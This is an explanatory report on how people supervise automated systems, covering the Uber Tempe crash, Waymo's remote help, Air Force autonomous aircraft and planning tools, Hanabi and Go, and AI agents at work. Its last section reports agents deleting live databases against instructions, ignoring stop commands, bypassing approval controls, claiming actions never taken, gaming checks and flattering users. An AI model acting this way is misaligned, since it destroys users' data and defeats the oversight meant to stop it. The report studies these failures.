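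In War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, two US officers and a civilian researcher propose broader training that would teach operators about the system's limits and their own tendency to take more risks with technology that feels safe. They would also monitor operators' performance and introduce AI gradually. Their case draws mainly on road-safety research and on car and airliner accidents, so it offers no direct evidence that such training would have helped a Patriot crew or the analyst who used the chatbot.

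### When speed is worth the risk

The main argument for these tools is that they let people handle more information in less time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI helped staff process vast amounts of data quickly during the Iran campaign, while people made the final decisions on what to strike. Officials also fear falling behind China. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says AI could improve awareness of the battlefield and lead to better-informed decisions, but it also describes significant risks.

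Missile defence is the strongest example of the danger of trusting a machine too little. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he supports a high degree of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. A crew that insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, and people would die as a result.

The argument from speed is weaker for targets that people can check in advance. The Minab site had been in US records for years, and the school had its own website. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that automation could help here too, by comparing target lists with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Someone would still have to investigate the mismatches. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that as early as 2017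 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

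## Drivers and remote staff behind automated cars

Some automated cars have a driver who must watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. The driver has to notice the problem unprompted, often within seconds. Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, but their software can send a question to a remote worker. That worker doesn't have to notice problems, but can help only if the software sends a question and the car can safely wait for the answer.

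### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

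The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
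| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never had enough history to predict that she was crossing. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

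By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than Uber allowed the software to. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. If the permitted braking could not prevent a crash after that second, the software would only sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

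Video shows that the operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking towards where she had put it.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The operator knew about this kind of danger but was looking at a phone. She had completed Uber's three-week course, in which trainees practised with motorised dummies simulating jaywalking pedestrians, and had supervised the software on this route 73 times.

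Uber had removed two other safeguards. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also stopped using a second operator the previous autumn, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

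Uber did little to check that operators were watching. Cameras filmed them, but managers rarely looked at the footage, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. She had started the show before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade after a long watch. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which may have made her confident that she could look away. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that raise an alert when an operator looks away for several seconds.

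### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Such cameras would probably have helped in Tempe, but drivers can also crash while looking straight at an obstacle. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers who supervised a highly reliable automated car. Seventy-six of them met an obstacle after 30 minutes of uneventful driving, and 21 of these (28%) hit it while looking at it.

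*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes how these 76 drivers were tested. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a car-shaped balloon or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The drivers could have glimpsed the object a few seconds earlier, before the car in front hid it. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

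The drivers had learned about the system's limits beforehand, 60 through classroom training and the other 16 through written instructions. The researchers gave examples of when to intervene, including objects in the lane. During the drive, anyone who looked away too long got a reminder to watch the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the others.

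Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the car could do. The drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it. Some of the Berlin trainees made a similar mistake when they accepted the machine's diagnosis after looking at readings that contradicted it.

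All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle. The researchers asked about this after the event, though, so the answers may partly reflect what had just happened. With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate could be from about 18% to 39%, rather than the 28% observed. People on a test track may also assume that the organisers won't let them hit anything dangerous.

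These results suggest that the NTSB's calculation for Tempe was a little optimistic. An attentive operator would have had time to stop, but might have used much of those 1.9 seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself.

A clear request to take over can remove that uncertainty. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that no drivers crashed when an automated car asked them to take over before they reached the same kind of obstacle, even though this car had allowed them to stop watching the road. But a car can make that request only if its software detects that it is reaching its limits. In Tempe, the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late for a useful request.

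### Takeover times and silent failures

Takeover time is the interval between a car's takeover request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites a collection of 520 cases from published studies, in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in that mean time.

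The mean takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. But giving everyone a very long warning is also a problem, since drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. They also found that real cars can give different results from simulators. In manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers, the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds.

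*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people take over faster if they have already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and slower if they are holding a phone or another device. Practice therefore seems to speed up the response, but a fast response can still be wrong. Similarly, airline pilots in surprise tests knew the manoeuvres but often chose badly.

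In a silent failure, the driver gets no request to take over and has to notice the problem. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise predictable failures of a car's automation, then exposed them to both predictable and unpredictable ones. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when the failure was predictable. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training contributed. But the result fits the Berlin finding that practice with one kind of failure does little to prepare drivers for another.

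Drivers may be slow to react even to ordinary hazards when the car is doing the driving. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising automation began to brake or steer later than people driving manually, and came closer to colliding. Pipkorn warns that simulators may exaggerate such effects, partly because people feel less at risk in them.

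In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads. They studied 6,206 of these in detail, leaving out takeovers for planned manoeuvres such as turns. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, so most were not simply reacting to the system switching itself off.

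In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because braking takes time to open up a gap. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average. The clips cannot show how often drivers miss a hazard altogether, because every clip contains a takeover.

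### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis don't depend on someone in the car staying alert. When its software has low confidence about what to do, a Waymo robotaxi can request help from remote staff. Il Messaggero's *Waymo deve ammettere* reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these staff, some of them in the Philippines, guide the cars but do not drive them. Remote guidance suits an isolated problem, such as a confusing delivery van on a quiet street, because the car can wait a few seconds for an answer.

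On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. At its peak, it affected 130,000 customers (Bloomberg Government, 2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes requests human confirmation that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It did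 not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't tell how far demand exceeded staff capacity.

The city's emergency management department advised residents to stay at home. City officials sharply criticised the stalled cars, according to Hoodline (2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should now demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

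### Why shared help runs out

A company can share a small remote team among many cars because the cars normally need help at different times. Suppose it has 600 cars on the road and ten remote workers, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On a normal day, each car needs help about once an hour. The resulting 600 requests an hour keep five workers busy on average, and if the requests arrive at random, only about 4% have to wait.

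During a power cut, each of the 600 cars might need help after every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, that would produce 3,600 requests an hour, but ten workers can answer only 1,200. The queue therefore grows until 400 cars are standing still. The other 200 send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the workers can answer, and a car waits about 20 minutes each time it needs help.

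Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave about 200 cars waiting roughly five minutes each. If the software sent requests for help only a quarter as often, the original ten workers could keep up. These numbers are invented, but they show why a team that is idle half the time on a normal day can be far too small for a power cut.

Real traffic can be worse than this calculation suggests, because stopped cars can block each other. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that this happened with some robotaxis in San Francisco. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. A worker could quickly answer a request from a car at the back of a jam, but the car would still be stuck behind the others.

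Waymo's main change was to reduce its cars' need for confirmation. It began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. It also started revising confirmation rules from its early, smaller deployment, and promised better emergency plans and further training for first responders.

This is probably the right fix for another power cut, but it removes some human checks along with the delays. How much that matters depends on how often a remote worker would have stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo has not published that figure. An earthquake would be a different problem, because roads might be damaged and the cars might lose the mobile connection they need to ask for help.

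### Wrong answers and the safety record

Remote staff can also give a wrong answer when only one car needs help. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

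The car was right to wait, but the remote worker failed to recognise what it had stopped for, and the worker's answer led it to break the law. Workers hurrying to clear a backlog might make such mistakes more often, so faster answers are not necessarily a good measure of remote help.

Other failures seem to lie in the software. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. A year later, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that it did so because most of the incidents had happened after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over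 risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after some drove past ramp closures into construction zones.

The most serious of these incidents for someone outside the car happened in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. A child ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Waymo says a human driver would have reacted later and hurt her more. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

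These incidents should be weighed against the large amount of driving that automated cars have done. By December 2025 Waymo had covered more than 100 million miles without a driver, and it says its record shows an improvement in road safety. Il Messaggero reports an industry claim that automated cars are ten times safer than human drivers. These claims come from the companies themselves, but a list of investigations is no better a measure of safety, because human drivers make many of the same mistakes; in Austin, for example, five other vehicles passed the same school bus.

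A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers would count crashes and injuries per mile on similar roads. But these counts would leave out most of the problems in San Francisco, where the cars blocked traffic by stopping rather than by crashing. Regulators would also need to know how long cars wait for help on the worst days, and how often remote staff give them the wrong answer.

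## Military and game-playing partners whose surprises may be right

Most people in the earlier cases got into trouble by following a machine that was wrong. People can also reject a machine that is right, especially when it does something they would never have done themselves. Training that only makes people more sceptical makes this mistake more likely.

Wrongly rejecting a machine's decision is harder to study than wrongly accepting one, because it seldom causes an accident. If a pilot overrides a good manoeuvre, the aircraft flies safely on another course and nobody learns what the manoeuvre would have achieved. Games make wrong rejections easier to study, because researchers can work out afterwards how good a move was.

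### A test pilot and an unexpected turn

The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The jets share core software, an AI agent that works out its own manoeuvres. Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these jets. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the software's first live flight on one of the jets.

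The agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed and choose which way to turn to stay inside an area marked on a map. This would be easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft then made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and he ordered it onto a heading the team had already planned. He wanted to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn, which could have caused a mid-air collision.

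Search does not say whether the turn would have taken the aircraft out of its area, so it may have been a mistake or just an odd way of doing the job. Overriding it was sensible in either case, because a safe heading was available and interrupting a test manoeuvre does little harm. In combat, an override could do much more harm. Search gives the example of an autonomous wingman that saves a fighter pilot's life by distracting an opponent.

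Air crews learn to treat unexpected machine behaviour as a malfunction. This works for conventional software, which should do only what its programmers specified. But the Air Force is paying for agents that find solutions their operators did not think of, and crews who stop an agent whenever it surprises them will lose those solutions. Search therefore wants a manual that teaches operators to expect surprises and "judge them on their merits". He has reviewed three draft volumes of flying manuals for the new aircraft, and says no existing guidance teaches operators to tell whether an agent's surprising behaviour is a good solution or a malfunction.

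The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Since he never used it, we can't tell from this test whether he was right.

### Judging a surprise in seconds

Search's manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, which can differ greatly from how hard it is for a person. A pilot with 20 years of experience in close air support might struggle to switch to stealth bombing. An agent trained for close air support over a rectangular area might switch to a strike mission more easily than to close air support over an area with a different shape. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot simply adjusts the route, but an agent may start cutting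 the corner to cover more ground.

The ratings would come from simulations that show how reliably the agent performs each task. Before a mission, planners would compare the conditions they expect with those the agent trained on. The rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare. Someone supervising patrols over fixed areas might manage hundreds of aircraft, but a fighter pilot chasing an enemy might be able to send only one command every five minutes. The same task would therefore count as riskier when the pilot is supervising.

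No experiment has shown that an operator could use such a manual under time pressure, and evidence from aviation and driving suggests it would be difficult. Airline pilots had trouble choosing familiar responses when an emergency surprised them, and some drivers on a test track hit an obstacle while waiting for the car to deal with it. Judging whether an agent's turn is right is harder, because the operator has to work out what the agent has detected and what it is trying to do.

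The operator could do much of this thinking before take-off. Suppose an agent acts correctly 98% of the time, and its operator is surprised by 5% of its correct actions and 80% of its incorrect ones. Surprising correct actions make up 4.9% of all actions and surprising incorrect ones 1.6%, so about three in four surprising actions are correct. The operator should therefore trust a surprising action less than the agent's overall reliability of 98% would suggest.

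The right response also depends on the stakes. With these numbers, the operator should override a surprise if letting an incorrect action continue would do more than about three times as much harm as stopping a correct one. Near other aircraft, where a mistake could cause a collision, that would mean overriding every surprise, even though most are correct. In empty sky, waiting could be better.

A pilot could remember a rule like this and apply it within seconds. But the pilot would be deciding in advance for a whole class of situations instead of judging each surprise on its merits. The rule also relies on good estimates of how often surprises are correct, which could become outdated after an update or when an enemy does something new. Search acknowledges that a single bug in the latest update can cause errors in a perfectly trained agent.

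The Air Force has begun putting fighter pilots in charge of these aircraft. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to one uncrewed jet, whose software worked out how to follow them. The Air Force wants 500 of these aircraft combat-ready by 2032. A pilot who gives only broad orders has no planned flight path to compare with what the aircraft does, so it will be harder to decide what counts as a surprise.

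### Battle plans from machines and people

Staff who plan an operation have more time than a pilot to consider an unusual idea. In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, in which software developers built planning tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

| Experiment | Task | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (April) | Identify which actions are possible and permissible in response to, say, an enemy unit | With the tools, crews decided seven times faster. The software made about as many errors as people. |
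| DASH 2 (July) | Match weapons to targets | The software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, and people produced 3 in 16 minutes. |
| DASH 3 (autumn) | Plan a full course of action | The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. |

In DASH 3, the best machine did far better than people in conditions that were new to both, according to an official account published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. The problems included investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The results are surprising because people had the advantage in novel conditions in this report's other cases.

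Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution about the comparison. The operators had mostly trained for air operations and had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They also used unclassified approximations of their usual systems. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, saying the group also included senior people.

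People and machines received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents, but people under pressure forgot or misremembered some of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so the problems were probably less novel for that tool than for the operators. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% appears to cover all the human plans. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

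The Air Force evaluated the plans and counted those it considered "viable and tactically valid". Breaking Defense's report does not explain who the judges were, what criteria they used or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Some faults are easy to agree on, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, as one type of flawed plan did in DASH 2. Other judgements depend more on the judge, and someone who expects standard tactics might reject a good but unusual plan. The score also shows only whether a plan could work, so brilliant and adequate plans count the same.

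### Why these scores do not measure the team

To measure how well people and the machine perform together, the Air Force would have to score the plans people chose after seeing the machine's suggestions against the plans that people and the machine each produced alone. DASH 1 came closest to this. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, explains that crews first worked without the tools and then used them on similar scenarios. Because every crew worked in that order, practice may account for some of the improvement.

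A reviewer could easily make a very good tool worse. If 97% of a tool's plans are viable, a reviewer who catches every bad plan must still wrongly reject no more than about 3% of the good ones to match the accuracy of accepting them all. If only 70% are viable, the reviewer could wrongly reject up to 43% of the good ones. This calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally, but they are often not equally serious. A commander who needs only one plan loses little by rejecting a good one if other good ones remain, but could lose lives by accepting a bad one.

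Checking also takes time. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds per solution, one person would need 50 hours to check one company's output. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that the errors were subtle and so take more expertise to correct, so 30 seconds is probably too low an estimate.

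Software can reduce this work by ranking the plans and showing people only the best few. Ohlund calls this having a human "on the loop", whereas a human "in the loop" helps create the options. If the software ranks well, people will see fewer bad plans, but if it favours conventional plans, they may never see a good plan that is surprising.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant, described some of the machine's plans as about 80% solutions that gave crews a starting point. If people usually correct such plans, the corrected versions could be better than what people or the machine produce alone, but the 97% and 48% figures do not measure that.

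A later experiment in May 2026 linked several tools and had operators test the software's reasoning and report its limits. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task and could do five or six with the tool. This is closer to a measure of team performance, but it is one officer's estimate of speed. The team had also had a week to practise, while the developers improved the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the data were still being analysed.

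### A card game with a partner nobody liked

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players try to stack cards of each suit in order, for a score of up to 25. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and they communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the partner's cards of one colour.

In 2021, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play Hanabi with two computer partners, without telling them which was which. One partner followed rules written by programmers. The other had learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. The researchers expected the learning program to do better with people too, because it had helped set a record for pairs of programs that had never played together.

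Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but all 29 participants preferred the rule-based one. They described the learned partner as unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well. One player called the rule-based partner "dumb but workable", while another got a headache from the stress of the learned partner's bad play. Most participants considered themselves experts, and experts were more likely to give up on the learned partner.

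Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, with 241 people, for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They found that a team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked their AI partner. How varied the partner's actions were, and how often it made moves that were clearly good or bad in the short term, were better predictors. One clearly bad move is discarding a card that the program has enough information to identify as playable.

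The learned partner's teams scored no higher in the 2021 study, so the result doesn't quite show that people reject good play because it looks strange. If two partners produce the same score, it is reasonable to prefer the one that is easier to understand.

### How training with copies creates a private language

A learned Hanabi program usually trains by self-play, playing huge numbers of games with copies of itself. The copies can develop conventions that nobody else knows. For example, a hint about red cards might come to mean "play your oldest card" and a hint about blue cards "discard your oldest card". The opposite convention would work equally well, and chance determines which one they settle on.

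A person who receives the red hint will probably take it to be about red cards and play the wrong one. The program's next move may then look foolish, because it depends on the partner having understood the hint. Two separately trained programs can misinterpret each other's hints in the same way. If the game produces ten such conventions, each with two equally good versions, the chance that two programs independently arrive at the same set is about one in a thousand. *The Hanabi Challenge* reported in 2019 that teams of separately trained programs scored only slightly above zero.

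Siu and colleagues tested a range of programs with copies of themselves and with unrelated programs.

| Program | Average score with a copy | Average score with unrelated programs |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief (learned, fourth level) | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| SmartBot (rules based on common human conventions) | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| Random legal moves | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Other-Play was designed to avoid arbitrary conventions like the red and blue one, which helps explain why it did best with unrelated programs. But Siu and colleagues included it partly because people had rated it poorly in earlier research. A program can play well with a variety of other programs and still be hard for people to follow.

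When an action depends on a partner's response, whether it is the right action depends partly on whether the partner can predict it. A hint in Hanabi is good only if the partner understands it, so the players who complained about bad hints were often right, even if a copy of the program would have responded to them correctly. Similarly, a turn by an autonomous aircraft that would be efficient in an empty sky can be dangerous if nearby pilots expect the aircraft to go the other way.

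Developers can make a learned partner easier to follow by having it act only on the information in the game, without relying on conventions, as the first level of Off-Belief does. They can also train it with a stand-in for human players. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a learned program that had practised with a rule-based partner derived from human games. The Lincoln Laboratory researchers also proposed having the AI explain a strange move after the game. They expected this to increase trust without changing how the AI plays, but had not yet tested it.

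### What Go players learned from a strange move

Go is a better test of whether people reject good surprises, because a strong move does not depend on a partner understanding it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators took it for a mistake, but later analysis showed that it was excellent, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the Hanabi study. Two games later, AlphaGo played a series of odd moves that were mistakes, and it lost. A spectator who had learned to trust every surprise after move 37 would have been wrong about those moves.

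Professional players have since had time to study such programs closely. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed people, players made better decisions and played previously unseen moves more often. Those new moves also became more strongly associated with good decisions.

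The timing suggests that players learned from the programs, though the study could not randomly assign some professionals to play without them. Players may also have memorised some of the programs' favourite moves without understanding them. And because a program judged the quality of the moves, those that resembled a program's style probably scored higher. This bias matters less in Go than in battle planning, because the best Go programs beat every human player and their judgement is hard to dispute.

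Go players learn under much better conditions than pilots supervising autonomous jets. After a game, they can return to a puzzling position, try other replies and see how the program's estimate of their winning chances changes. The rules never change, and every game has a clear result.

The Air Force could recreate some of these conditions by recording every override and replaying it in a simulator, once with the pilot's intervention and once without. Pilots would then see which of the manoeuvres they stopped would have worked, which they can't find out in flight. The replays would also supply the estimates needed to write a rule about overriding. They would be most reliable for geometry, such as whether a turn would have kept the aircraft inside its area, and least reliable where the outcome depended on what an enemy would have done next.

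## People supervising AI agents in software and office work

Someone who gives an AI agent a job on a computer may see only a message that the job is done, after the agent has read files, run commands and perhaps written to other people. By contrast, a pilot supervising an autonomous aircraft can at least see it make a turn they dislike. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software. People also use agents to manage inboxes, buy things and tidy up office files.

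### What changes over many steps

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent acts on its own and builds each step on the ones before. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 50-step job without error only 61% of the time. Real agents do better because they fix many of their own mistakes, but any they miss can affect later work.

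*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error by Lovable's agent, which builds apps for users. The agent wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The publishing process didn't catch the error, and more than 170 apps went out with it. One exposed 18,697 user records.

The agent's account of its work can also be wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a user whose agent reported updating 15 files. The user later found that it had not updated one of them. Anyone who reads only the agent's summary will miss an error like this, however good their judgement.

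### Deleted databases and emails

Some of an agent's actions also cannot be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database, although the company's founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything. According to Wang and colleagues, the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

At another company, PocketOS, a Cursor agent was doing a routine job on a test version of the software. It used an access key created for managing web domains that also allowed deletions in the live system. The agent deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to read the command, understand it and stop it.

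In a third case, the user did notice in time to save some of her data. A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI do what people intend, saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting emails from her inbox in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

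Better discernment would not have prevented any of these users' losses. The Meta director recognised the error and responded correctly, but her stop command didn't work. The founder had forbidden the action in advance. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent treats a prohibition in its instructions as one request among others, whereas a technical restriction would have made the deletion impossible.

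Even a technical restriction can fail if its designers had only people in mind. Amazon normally requires two people to approve a change to its live systems. In December 2025, its Kiro agent was fixing a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that rule. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

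### What users say goes wrong

Incidents like these make the news because they are dramatic. To study everyday failures, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. Using a language model to help search and classify the posts, they found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

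| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
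| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a check without doing the job |

Wang and colleagues took 695 cases from two public databases of AI incidents and identified 12 kinds of failure. The most common, in 261 cases, was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. None of the 12 kinds covers agents that keep running without making progress, the most common single failure on Reddit, presumably because wasted time and money rarely make the news.

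Wang and colleagues' collection also includes many chatbots and voice assistants, so cases can be compared by how independently the system was working. People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy cases (22%), compared with 6 of the 453 low-autonomy cases (1%). The researchers draw no conclusions from such differences because public databases are not a representative sample. Still, one would expect a gap this large if agents finish serious actions before returning control.

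Reddit posts cannot show how common each failure is, so Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 heavy users of agents. About half worked in software engineering. Each person read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failures and said whether they had experienced each one.

| Failure | Users who had met it |
|---|---|
| Gives in to the user despite the evidence | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 13 of 16 |
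| Sounds more certain than it should | 13 of 17 |
| Runs on without making progress | 11 of 17 |
| Bypasses a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Passes a check without doing the job | 4 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 1 of 14 |

Users rated bypassing security and exposing information as the most serious failures, at 4.2 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). People can report only failures they have noticed, so the figures in the last three rows of the table are probably too low, perhaps by a lot.

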